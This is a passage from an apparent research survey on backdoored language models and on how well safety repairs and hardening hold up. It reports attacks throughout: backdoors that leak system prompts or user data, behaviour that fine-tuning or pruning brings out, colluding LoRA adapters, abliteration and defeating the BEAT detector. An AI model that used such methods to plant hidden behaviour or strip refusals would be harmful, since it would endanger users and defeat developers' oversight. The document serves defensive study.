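A planted behaviour may also have to survive fine-tuning by users who aren't trying to remove it. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it. After fine-tuning on an unrelated task, the backdoor still succeeded about 40% of the time. That is a large loss for the attacker, but leaks at that rate would still be serious for the developer.

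Training that rewards completed tasks may leave a backdoor intact. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents with backdoors that leak users' confidential data. Reinforcement learning that rewarded completed tasks made the agents better at those tasks without removing the backdoor. The reward did not discourage leaks, because an agent can leak data and still finish its task.

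Further training can even make a planted behaviour more useful to the attacker. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that lets the publisher of a model recover the data that someone else later trains it on. The attacker recovered more of the data as the victim went from one training pass over it to ten. Longer training also makes the model memorise more, so the backdoor itself may not have grown stronger. According to the paper, the backdoor survives because its instruction looks nothing like the victim's data, so training on that data barely affects it. This corresponds to a dot product close to zero in the calculation above.

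All of these attacks involve behaviour other than answering harmful requests, so there is no obvious reason why a repair that restores refusal would affect them. For example, a model that refuses every dangerous question can still leak its instructions.

Tests of persistence should also separate training meant to remove harmful behaviour from training for ordinary use. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) trains the model in two rounds, first on a clean version of the data that the attacker had poisoned, as a defender might, and then on programming and maths problems, as a customer might. Most tests include only one of these rounds.

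### A backdoor designed to survive repair

Zhang and colleagues also built their own backdoor, which made the hidden behaviour resemble safe behaviour. On Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded 98.6% of the time before repair, 98.1% after standard realignment, 97.6% after BEEAR, 96.6% after CROW and 100% after pruning. A defender would have had no cause for concern from the model's refusals without the trigger, when it answered only 1.4% of harmful requests, or from its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, which was 47.2% compared with 48.3% for the original model.

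The backdoor also survived repair on other models. Across eight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, its success rate after standard realignment was at least 85.6%. The lowest rate after any repair at its usual strength was 76.4%, with BEEAR on Llama-2-7B. On Llama-3.1-70B, the rate rose slightly after realignment, from 93.3% to 95.7%.

One control shows that this persistence came from the attack's design. When Zhang and colleagues left out one component, the backdoor's success rate before repair was almost as high, at 96.2%, but realignment then removed the backdoor completely. A high success rate before repair is therefore a poor predictor of whether a backdoor will survive it.

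The attacker in this study neither knows nor controls the repair's data or settings. If such an attacker can already keep 85.6% or more after realignment, learning those details can add at most about 14 points, so keeping them private would have protected the defender very little.

However, Zhang and colleagues had some knowledge of how realignment affected the attack. They compared five versions on Llama after realignment and adopted the one that survived best. The other versions that kept the essential component retained between 78.9% and 94.7%.

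### What a stronger repair costs

Zhang and colleagues then increased the strength of two repairs on Llama-3.1-8B. An epoch is one pass over the repair data.

| Repair | Attack success rate | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 47.2% |
| Realignment, 3 epochs (standard) | 98.1% | 42.3% |
| Realignment, 5 epochs | 85.6% | 41.8% |
| Realignment, 7 epochs | 4.3% | 38.1% |
| Pruning, 20% of weights | 100.0% | 41.4% |
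| Pruning, 30% | 98.1% | 38.3% |
| Pruning, 40% | 60.6% | 33.7% |
| Pruning, 50% | 0.9% | 21.8% |

Seven epochs of realignment almost eliminated the backdoor but lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by 9.1 points. More than half of that drop came in the first three epochs, which did not weaken the backdoor. Pruning did much more damage, and the model had lost more than half of its score by the time the backdoor was gone.

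A defender would have trouble using this table in practice, because measuring the values in the middle column requires the trigger. Without the trigger, the model answered between 0.4% and 1.4% of harmful requests at every length of realignment. The defender would see a model that looked as safe at the start as it did after each further epoch, while its exam scores kept falling, and would have no visible reason to continue to the seventh epoch.

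Still, repeating the same 300 examples seven times is a crude way to strengthen a repair. More varied examples, mixed with ordinary tasks, might remove the backdoor with less loss of utility, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. Their results measure the loss from only one way of removing this backdoor.

Knowledge of the attack helped the defender much more than extra training did. Zhang and colleagues designed a second realignment method for a defender who knows how the backdoor works but not what triggers it. With the same training settings as standard realignment, it cut the backdoor's success rate to 4.3% and left the MMLU-Pro score at 42.9%, about the same as after standard realignment. The share of prompts on which the model followed instructions exactly fell from 74.9% to 60.6%. They don't report that measure for standard realignment, so realignment in general may cause this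 loss. A defender who also knew the trigger removed the backdoor entirely, but the share of prompts with instructions followed exactly fell to 53.2%.

Publishing an attack therefore helps defenders, at least until the attacker changes it. Zhang and colleagues tested part of this with BEAT, a detector that looks for triggers in incoming requests. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, BEAT's usual settings caught 98% of triggered requests to the *Sleeper Agents* copy but none of those to the new backdoor. A more thorough setting caught at least 97% of triggered requests to the new backdoor on one set of test prompts, but on another its detection rate was no higher than its false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues then trained a modified backdoor, which took about as long as the original, and detection on the first set fell to zero.

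The attackers designed the test themselves, which is a common weakness of attack papers. They chose the trigger, used a single random seed, and mostly ran the repairs at default settings that nobody had tuned against this kind of backdoor. The results were consistent across eight models, so they are unlikely to be luck. But the informed repair shows that the backdoor depends on the defender not expecting it.

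### Harmful behaviour that fine-tuning brings out

A backdoor that survives repair is present in the released model, so a defender who guessed the trigger could find it. Behaviour activated by fine-tuning is harder to find, because no prompt reliably reveals it before the victim trains the model. In *Watch your steps* (2025), Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues trained small language models to behave safely when released but harmfully after simulated fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned one of these models, Llama-3.2-3B, on four harmless datasets and compared it with an ordinary copy.

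| Later training data | Harmful requests answered, ordinary model | Harmful requests answered, attacked model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Programming | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Maths | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

The comparison with the ordinary copy matters because even harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal. On programming data, this safety drift alone produces a rate of 42.7%, and the attack adds about 47 points. Across the four datasets, the attack adds between 44 and 71 points. The attacker didn't need to know what data the victim would use.

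Here the model passed its safety tests and the fine-tuning data were harmless, yet the training brought out the harmful behaviour. The attacker has made the dot product in the calculation at the start of this section negative, so ordinary learning strengthens the hidden behaviour. This undermines many users' assumption that a clean model trained on clean data gives a clean result. It also undermines the related assumption of defenders who fine-tune a suspicious model on harmless examples and expect it to forget whatever an attacker planted. A defender who measures damage before deciding whether to repair would leave this model alone, because it scores slightly better than the ordinary one.

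Preparing the 3B model for the attack reduced its score on programming problems from 56.7 to 42.7 and on maths problems from 68.5 to 56.4, so anyone who compared it with the original would have reason to be suspicious. Gloaguen and colleagues tested no model with more than 3 billion parameters, because the attack needs much more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning.

Whether the hidden behaviour activates also depends heavily on how the victim trains the model. In a test where the behaviour was inserting advertising, a smaller Llama model advertised in 43.6% of answers after full fine-tuning on medical questions. With LoRA the rate was 8.8%, and at three other learning rates it was below 5%. Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust to users' choices, but these numbers hardly support that. Still, a publisher whose model many people download needs only some of them to train it in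 a way that activates the behaviour.

This study did not test safety realignment as the later training. One result suggests that realignment might suppress the hidden behaviour. After training on general instructions, whose answers contain no advertising, the same model advertised in only 0.1% of answers. Refusal examples would train against harmful compliance in a similar way. It is not known whether the behaviour would then return during a customer's next round of fine-tuning.

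### Backdoors that return after a repair

Research on image models gives some reason to worry about that next round. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) attacked image encoders, networks that turn pictures into a form other classifiers can build on. They planted a backdoor, then suppressed it before release in a way that clean fine-tuning reversed.

Earlier attacks of this kind often required the victim to leave part of the network unchanged, or to train on data much like the attacker's. *Poison-then-Hide* worked even when the victim retrained the whole network, and it tolerated larger differences in data. In one experiment, the attackers prepared an encoder with one collection of aerial photographs, and the victim fine-tuned all of it on another. The trigger then switched 87.5% of eligible pictures to the class the attackers wanted, compared with 17.9% for an image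 version of Gloaguen and colleagues' method.

The attackers still needed to predict the victim's task well enough to collect similar data. This is a stronger assumption than in the language model study, where general-purpose data worked best.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how researchers count success. Jin and colleagues tested several attacks on medical images in which the attackers' chosen answer was "no tumor". An older attack succeeded 57.0% of the time by the usual measure, which also counts images that really show no tumour. A stricter measure counts only images that do show a tumour and that the model had classified correctly. Among those, the trigger changed the answer just 1.9% of the time. *Poison-then-Hide*'s success rate fell much less under the stricter measure, from 91.9% to 71.8%.

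Jin and colleagues also tried seven defences. Six either failed to remove the backdoor reliably without a large loss of utility or stopped working after further clean fine-tuning. The seventh detected and repaired the backdoor, but only in CLIP, one family of image models. The models tested are classifiers with a fixed list of answers, so the percentages don't carry over to language models. But a test of a language model done straight after a repair can also miss behaviour that comes back when a customer trains the model again, and most repair papers do no later test.

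### Pruning, quantization and merging as triggers

Besides training downloaded models, people compress them by pruning or quantization, or merge them with other models to combine their abilities. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) trained models to be safe as released but harmful after simulated versions of these changes. Their Llama-3.1-8B complied with 6% of harmful requests before any change, 94% after Wanda pruning, and 98% after merging with a model they had checked was safe.

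The hidden behaviour appeared in more than 20% of answers in 137 of 156 combinations of four models, three kinds of hidden behaviour and 13 methods of changing a model. Success varied with the method, even within quantization, where harmful compliance on Llama ranged from 11% to 96%. Fine-tuning on one harmless dataset set off the behaviour, but fine-tuning on another did not. The attack reduced Llama's average benchmark performance by about 9%.

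Repairs use operations similar to those of the general-purpose methods that Zhan and colleagues tested. Antidote prunes weights, SafeMERGE blends layers with those of a safer model, and Q-realign works through quantization. A publisher could in principle prepare a model that becomes harmful because someone repairs it. But the repairs differ from the general-purpose methods in ways that could matter. For instance, Antidote deletes the weights that respond most strongly to harmful text, while Wanda, a general-purpose method, deletes those that contribute least. Q-realign chooses its settings specifically to restore refusal. Nobody appears to have tested whether any published repair would make such a model harmful.

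Pruning completely removed the backdoor studied in *Sleeper Agents* but activated the one in *All-in-One*. A defender who prunes an unknown model as a precaution can't tell in advance which will happen, and has to test the result.

Defenders might be able to use the same sensitivity as a test. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest adding random noise to a copy of the model, or quantizing it, to bring out dormant behaviour without a full fine-tune. This would often expose Zhan and colleagues' main attack, which also activated under five of six compression methods that they hadn't prepared it for. But a more selective attack could escape detection. When Zhan and colleagues prepared a model only for pruning of individual weights, or only for merging, the hidden behaviour never appeared under the other changes they tried, so a clean result after one kind of change is weak evidence about the others.

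### Adapters that are harmless apart

Merging creates a further problem when the attacker supplies more than one of the parts. In *Colluding LoRA* (2026), Sihao Ding trained pairs of LoRA adapters for tasks such as maths or imitating Shakespeare's style. With either adapter loaded alone, the model performed the advertised task and refused harmful requests. Loading both suppressed refusal, even without a trigger in the user's prompt.

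On Qwen2.5-7B, each adapter alone had an attack success rate of 0.0% on AdvBench. With both loaded, the rate was 100.0% according to one automated judge and 91.1% according to another. The pair reached 98.2% on Llama-3-8B. The attack succeeded less often on HarmBench, probably because training used examples from AdvBench. General knowledge scores barely changed. Merging either adapter with an unrelated programming adapter didn't cause the same loss of safety, so the particular pair was responsible, not merging in general.

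An attacker has to persuade someone to use both adapters, perhaps by publishing them as a set. This makes the attack less likely to succeed than a single harmful upload, but it exploits the fact that platforms check adapters one at a time. A platform with 10,000 adapters would need almost 50 million checks to examine every pair, and it could not feasibly test all larger groups.

Ding also checked whether Safe LoRA's comparison with the alignment directions would expose the adapters. The adapters' scores mostly fell between those of a harmless adapter and an openly harmful one, without a clear gap on either side. Safe LoRA looks for updates that stray from alignment, and an attacker can split a harmful change into two updates that each look fairly normal. Ding tested the score as a detector, but *Colluding LoRA* doesn't report what happens when a defender uses Safe LoRA to repair the merged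 model.

The user who combines the adapters can find the problem much more easily than the platform can, because that user has only one combination to check. Testing the merged model with ordinary harmful requests would expose the problem immediately, and the defender could then repair it as a single damaged model. Repairing each adapter before merging could easily leave the problem in place, since neither adapter behaves harmfully without the other.

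## Attacking the repaired model again

An attacker who holds the weights starts from a copy of the repaired model, so any resistance has to be in the weights already. Attackers who plant backdoors or split a harmful change between two adapters act earlier, before the defender does.

Most research on this attacker concerns hardening, in which a developer treats an aligned model before release so that later harmful training will fail. Developers act this early because, as *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains, someone who holds the weights can use any data and any training objective, so a defence that depends on controlling either stops working at release.

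Results for hardened models apply to repaired models only by analogy. But if further training can undo hardening, which is designed to resist it, it can probably also undo repairs, most of which are designed only to restore refusal.

### Two ways to resist harmful training

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *One Step to the Side*, a paper they have since revised and retitled *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen hardening methods. They start from what the attacker needs. Let L_h(θ) be the model's loss on harmful answers, which is low when the model readily gives them, and let L_c(θ) be its loss on ordinary tasks. The attack succeeds only if further training reaches weights θ′ where

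L_h(θ′) ≤ τ_h and L_c(θ′) ≤ τ_c

The thresholds τ_h and τ_c are the minimum harmfulness and capability the attacker needs from the model. A defence can stop the attack by keeping the model below either threshold.

Twelve of the fifteen methods block the first condition with a strategy that Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring. The developer tries to surround the released weights with a region where harmful training makes no useful progress. The gradient of L_h there may be close to zero, point away from any weights useful to the attacker, or lead only to a plateau where the harmful loss stays high after many steps.

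The other three methods use self-destruction, which blocks the second condition. Harmful training works, but it ruins the model along the way. One of the three, SEAM, does this by controlling the angle between two gradients. Write g_h for the gradient of the harmful loss and g_c for the gradient of the ordinary loss. By the same one-step approximation as for hidden behaviour, a harmful training step of size η changes the ordinary loss by roughly

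L_c(θ − ηg_h) − L_c(θ) ≈ −η g_h · g_c

SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in opposing directions, which makes their dot product negative and the change in ordinary loss positive. If both gradients have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart, their dot product is −0.5, and a step of size 0.01 raises the ordinary loss by 0.005. A thousand such steps would raise it by 5, enough to wreck a language model, if the gradients stayed opposed throughout. The developer can train them to be opposed at the released weights but can't keep them opposed once the attacker changes those weights.

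SDD (Self-Degraded Defense), from Chen and colleagues, instead trains the model to answer harmful requests with high-quality but irrelevant text, such as instructions for making coffee. Later training on harmful examples makes these answers less likely. Because the answers are competent ordinary writing, the model's general ability should fall too. Chen and colleagues prove that this collapse can happen under certain conditions, which does not establish that it will happen in a real model.

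An SDD model also doesn't refuse harmful requests. Chen and colleagues deliberately require only that it not give harmful answers. A developer could apply SDD at any stage of training, including after a customer's fine-tuning, but it wouldn't be a safety repair in the usual sense.

### Four loss templates

The fifteen methods also differ in how their training represents the future attacker. Each starts from a standard alignment loss, L_align, which rewards refusing harmful requests and doing well on ordinary tasks. Most methods build on this loss in one of four ways, and a few combine two.

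| Template | What the developer minimises | Assumption about the attacker | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | max L_align(θ + δ) over small disturbances δ, plus λL_c(θ) | The attack moves the model only a limited distance | Vaccine, VAA, LoX |
| Information removal | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αP(θ) | The attack needs internal features that the defence has scrambled | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ is the model after a simulated attack | The real attack resembles the simulation | Booster, TAR, CTRAP |
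| Coupling | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | Harmful progress keeps costing ordinary ability | SEAM, SDD |

Vaccine finds the disturbance to the model's internal states that most damages its alignment, then trains the model to withstand it. RepNoise uses the penalty P to push the model's internal states on harmful text towards random noise, which leaves little information for later training to use. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning during its own training, and uses the penalty R to adjust the starting weights so that the model still tends to refuse afterwards. CTRAP has the same mathematical form as TAR but the opposite aim. It trains the model so that, after a simulated attack, it answers harmless requests with a fixed error message.

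All four templates protect the model against a limited attacker. TAR, for example, constrains the model's behaviour during a simulated attack of K steps, but not after that. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, simulated between 4 and 16 steps when they trained their version of TAR, while a real attacker can take thousands.

LoX is the closest of the fifteen to a repair, because a developer applies it after alignment training is finished. It estimates a small set of directions that matter for safety and pushes the weights further along them, which should leave the model in a flatter region where refusal is harder to remove. RESTA also adds a safety direction to finished weights, but its purpose is to cancel existing damage. This similarity suggests that RESTA might also add some durability if the safety vector is strong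 enough. RESTA's original tests provide no evidence on this, and too strong a vector can break the model.

### Early warnings about durability

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) is an early re-examination of two defences, RepNoise and TAR. According to Zloczower and colleagues, it showed that a safeguard could survive one fine-tuning setup and then fail after small changes, such as shuffling the data differently or using different training software. These changes are not adaptive attacks, because an attacker could make them by accident without having heard of either defence.

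*TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that its developers used to run nine attacks on 21 open models, cites earlier work on how long these defences last. The designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, but when other researchers attack the defences, the best last only several hundred steps. The designers' own tests therefore seem to overstate durability by roughly a factor of ten or more.

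### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Zloczower and colleagues then tested six of the fifteen defences by running one harmful fine-tuning attack for much longer than in a short test. The six were Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and a method based on unlearning. They applied each defence to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They attacked the undefended models in the same way, and saved 21 versions of the model during each run to see how quickly its safety declined.

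Their harmfulness score is the average rating a judge model gives to answers to 1,000 harmful requests that the attacker did not train on. The judge rates each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it is for the request, so the score is not an attack success rate. They measured capability by accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, it rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same stage of training as in the undefended model. So where a defence delayed the attack, the delay was often short.

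On Llama-3.1-8B, the defences made almost no difference. At the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. The harmfulness score of Llama-2-7B with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its capability rose from 45.1% to 53.7%.

Self-destruction worked only partially. The harmfulness of Zephyr-7B with CTRAP rose from 0.028 to 0.521, and its capability fell from 57.4% to 50.1%, a real loss but not the collapse that CTRAP is supposed to cause. VAA, an anchoring method, came closest to causing a collapse. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 as capability dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, close to the score expected from guessing. However, an attacker could stop training at the peak.

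VAA on Zephyr was the exception. Harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate, though it still finished above its level at release. VAA also reduced the model's capability, which was 42.5% at the start of the attack, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model. Low capability alone doesn't explain the result, since Llama-2 with Vaccine started at a similar level and became far more harmful. VAA may have been hard to remove from this model, or the attack may have needed more time. Zloczower and colleagues point out that even their longest attack was limited to 3,375 steps.

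These 72 runs all used the same attack and varied only its length, so they provide evidence about the effect of a longer attack but little about what an attacker would gain from reading the defence papers. The first version of the paper also reported a defence-aware attack that broke every defence tested, but the current main text omits it.

The experiment has other limits. Each combination of model, defence and learning rate was run only once, all the attacks used one dataset, and none of the six defences came from the information-removal template. Zloczower and colleagues also used the 600 capability questions to choose the settings for each defence. But 72 rises out of 72 are hard to attribute to chance. An attacker who knew the defences could always fall back on this attack.

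### Attacks that involve no training

Someone who has the model's weights can attack it without training it. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM against two attacks that were already well known. Abliteration edits the weights to suppress the direction in the model's internal states that is associated with refusal, and prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. Neither attack requires knowledge of TAR or SEAM.

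The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of harmful requests, before and after abliteration.

| Requests | Ordinary aligned model | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three sets. It is designed to make a model destroy itself when someone trains it on harmful answers, but abliteration involves no such training. The edit made the SEAM model harmful without destroying it, and its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

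TAR held up better, but the results are less clear. Kuo and colleagues report that the TAR model answered 33% of HarmBench requests after abliteration in one comparison and 77% in another. It answered 29% before any attack, so it was not very safe to begin with. TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score to 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model.

Kuo and colleagues obtained these success rates by trying up to 96 versions of the edit and counting a request as answered if any version produced a harmful answer. When they chose a single version in advance, using separate requests, it succeeded against SEAM on 58% of BeaverTails, 84% of AdvBench and 8% of HarmBench. Five versions were enough to reach 90% on HarmBench. Against TAR, the single version succeeded on 6%, 30% and 40% of the three sets. Counting success by any version is fair for an attacker who has the model's weights, because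 they can keep several edited copies and put each question to all of them, but it would overstate how often any one copy gives a harmful answer.

Prefilling was much weaker on this model, usually adding a few percentage points, but it mattered more on smaller ones. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama defended with SEAM, abliteration alone succeeded 41% of the time on BeaverTails and prefilling alone 20%, but the two together succeeded 80% of the time.

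SPECTRA restores safety by strengthening the fine-tuned model's push along a refusal direction. Abliteration does nearly the reverse by removing such a direction. If a repair makes refusal depend heavily on one direction, an attacker may find the repair easy to undo. Kuo and colleagues did not test SPECTRA, so this is a conjecture, but a defender could check it with little effort.

Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates abliteration during training and teaches the model to stay safe after it. On a small Gemma model, ART cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, though the model then refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

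A second experiment on Llama-3.1-8B compared resistance to editing with resistance to harmful fine-tuning, using BeaverTails requests.

| Defence | Success of fine-tuning | Success of abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART made the model harder to edit but not harder to retrain. Combining it with TAR helped against both attacks, but each still succeeded on a large share of requests. TAR did much worse against abliteration here than in the first experiment, where abliteration succeeded on 26% of the same kind of requests. The two experiments used different setups, so TAR's durability may depend a good deal on how the developer trains it.

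All the defences that Kuo and colleagues tested leave the model's harmful knowledge largely in place. The researchers conclude that lasting protection would require removing that knowledge, which is a much larger job than restoring refusal.

### Spreading refusal across more neurons

Refusal often depends on a small share of a model's neurons. An attacker who finds those neurons can switch them off and leave most of the model's abilities intact. Two defences from 2026 train the model to refuse without them, and both groups of defenders tested the result against an attacker who knew about the defence.

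In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) present a method called ABS-Align. They rank the neurons that seem most important for safety, then switch them off in stages while training the model to prefer safe answers to harmful ones. Once all these neurons are off, any refusal must come from elsewhere in the network. They then switch the neurons back on, which leaves the model with both the old route to refusal and the new one.

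To test against an informed attacker, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko ran TwinBreak, an attack that repeatedly finds and removes safety neurons, for up to 15 rounds instead of the usual five. They ran it for five rounds on the undefended models. Scores run from 0 to 1, as in Zloczower and colleagues' experiments.

| Model | No defence | ABS-Align, 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
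| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

This is good evidence that ABS-Align resists this particular attack. For three of the models, the score had almost stopped rising by the fifteenth round. Qwen's had more than doubled and was still rising, so the test ended too soon for that model. In control runs on Gemma, the same training left the five-round score at 0.52 with no neurons switched off and at 0.50 with random neurons switched off, so the choice of neurons matters.

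But this informed attacker only ran TwinBreak for longer, the same method Dashtbani and Dmitrienko had used to find the safety neurons. On Qwen, a different pruning attack, NeuroStrike, scored 0.44 without any adaptation, compared with the informed attacker's 0.29 after 15 rounds. On the other three models, NeuroStrike scored lower than the informed attacker. An obvious next test would be to give NeuroStrike a larger budget on Qwen.

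The second defence, NeuronGuard, works during a customer's fine-tuning. It could therefore suit a provider that lets customers take their models away. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, add a safety loss with three parts to the customer's training:

L_safe = L_refuse + L_ablated + L_consistent

The first part trains the model to refuse harmful requests. The second trains it to refuse them while its current safety neurons are switched off. The third keeps the model's answers similar whether those neurons are on or off. As refusal spreads to new neurons, the method finds those and switches them off too.

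The safety gradient often conflicts with the gradient for the customer's task. When it does, NeuronGuard picks one of the two at random, calls it g₁, and removes the part that opposes the other, g₂:

g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

The result is at right angles to g₂, so to a first approximation it no longer undoes progress on the other goal.

NeuroStrike's success rate on a Llama model fine-tuned to classify film reviews fell from 89% to 4%, while accuracy on the reviews went from 93% to 92%. When the list of safety neurons was drawn up once at the start and never updated, NeuroStrike succeeded 29% of the time.

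Gao and colleagues built two attacks for an adversary with full knowledge of NeuronGuard. One repeats the defence's search for safety neurons over five rounds and removes the ones it finds, and the other searches with a more flexible classifier. The attacks succeeded 9% and 5% of the time against NeuronGuard. Against the undefended model they succeeded 83% and 75% of the time, less than the 89% that NeuroStrike achieved without any knowledge of the defence. The informed attacks may therefore be weaker in general, which would make their failure against NeuronGuard less impressive. Gao and colleagues also tested them on only one model and one task.

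NeuronGuard's mathematical guarantee applies only to a narrow kind of attacker. Suppose a layer has s safety neurons, the attacker can exploit each one independently with probability α, and the defence covers a fraction ρ of them. The chance of exploiting at least one falls from 1 − (1 − α)^s to 1 − (1 − α)^((1 − ρ)s). With 100 neurons, an α of 0.05 and 80% coverage, it falls from 99.4% to 64.2%. The proof assumes that the attacker disturbs only the safety neurons and cannot affect the covered ones. It also compares upper limits on the attack success rate, and reducing an upper limit doesn't guarantee that the rate itself falls.

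The largest gap in both papers is that neither tests whether the repair survives further training. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude further training from their threat model, and Gao and colleagues don't test it, although they assume an attacker with full access to the weights. The repairs may not survive it, since Kuo and colleagues found that ART made a model much harder to edit but no harder to retrain. ABS-Align and NeuronGuard might do better because they spread refusal more widely than ART does, but an attacker who retrains the whole model doesn't need to find the neurons involved in refusal.

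### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

The attacker and defender keep taking turns if the defender can get the model back or repairs each new version that appears online. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang and colleagues first compared six fine-tuning methods over a single round, using each both to remove safety and to restore it.

The most effective attack used odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which trains a model to imitate one set of answers and favour it over another. The attack raised the average share of unsafe answers across four models from 29% to 75%. Gemma-2-9B was the hardest to damage. ORPO raised its share of unsafe answers from 2% to 80%, while none of the other five methods raised it above 23%.

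Direct preference optimization (DPO) was the most effective repair overall. For a harmful request x with a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe answer y⁻, it minimises

−log σ(β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)])

where π₀ is the probability before the repair and the other symbols mean the same as in the unlearning loss, NPO. The loss falls as the safe answer becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one. DPO doesn't require the model to copy the safe answer word for word. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why it generalises well from varied safety data, while methods based on imitation pick up surface wording.

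DPO also reduced utility more than the other repairs, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, and it was less effective when the attacker had used LoRA. Other repairs could also reduce utility. When Zhang and colleagues used LoRA and a weaker safety dataset to repair a Llama model that an attack had barely affected, its average utility fell from 77.5 to 55.8. They attribute this kind of loss largely to the model no longer following instructions about answer format.

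Repair sometimes made a model less safe. Most of the attacks had failed on Gemma, and realigning the nearly intact Gemma models with LoRA or ORPO increased their share of unsafe answers. A defender who realigns every downloaded model as a precaution could therefore make some safe ones less safe.

Zhang and colleagues tested repeated rounds only on Llama-3.1-8B, alternating attack and repair five times. They used ORPO for both, so the test can't show how DPO would hold up over several rounds. Attack and repair both became less effective over the rounds. Utility kept falling modestly when measured after attacks, but only fluctuated when measured after repairs.

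The repair's success depended heavily on the choice of safety data. With the weaker dataset, the first repair reduced the share of unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%. In later rounds the share settled at about 77%, and neither attack nor repair changed it much. Even when the defender reused the attacker's examples with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, the repair did not simply reverse the attack. One likely reason is that each round trains a new adapter on top of the merged results of all earlier rounds, so a repair counteracts the harmful changes without removing them.

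The growing resistance to attack should give a defender little reassurance. The attacker in this experiment used the same data and method every time, but a real attacker could change either. Anyone who has the weights can also keep a copy of the model from the first round and attack that copy again, which avoids the damage that builds up over later rounds.

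## Secrecy, randomness and what to publish

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Cryptographers now use Kerckhoffs's principle to mean that a system should stay secure when everything about it except its key is public. A key is a small secret that users can easily replace, while replacing a design is slow and expensive once thousands of people rely on it. Security therefore shouldn't depend on hiding the design.

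The design of a published repair is already public, so anything kept secret has to be a separate key. A good key is hard to guess, and an attack prepared for one key fails against the others. Repairs can easily meet the first condition, but the second is much harder to meet.

### What could serve as a key

Keeping the refusal used in one-example realignment secret would hide little, although repair data is the obvious thing to keep private. Zhang and colleagues compared the training signal from each of three general refusals with the average signal from their whole safety set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94 across four models, so an attack that withstood repair with one refusal would probably withstand repair with most others.

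Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, built a defence with something much closer to a real key. Their method, BackdoorAlign, gives the model a backdoor that makes it safer. The provider writes a few safety examples, each a harmful request with a refusal, and puts a secret string k of 150 random tokens in front of each example's system prompt. It then mixes them into the customer's data and minimises

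−Σ log π(a | s, u) − Σ log π(a | k + s, u)

The first sum runs over the customer's examples and the second over the safety examples. The request is u, the system prompt is s, the answer is a, and π is the probability the model gives to that answer. The model learns to refuse harmful requests when k is present. When the model is in use, the provider adds k to every request, and the customer never sees it.

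BackdoorAlign prevents damage during fine-tuning instead of repairing it afterward, though a provider could presumably use the same kind of string in a later realignment. Wang and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 harmful examples and 11 safety examples. The original model's attack success rate was 3.3%.

| Safety examples in training | Secret string added in use | Attack success rate |
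|---|---|---|
| None | No | 94.9% |
| 11, without the string | No | 34.9% |
| 11, without the string | Yes | 33.1% |
| 11, with the string | No | 26.2% |
| 11, with the string | Yes | 3.6% |

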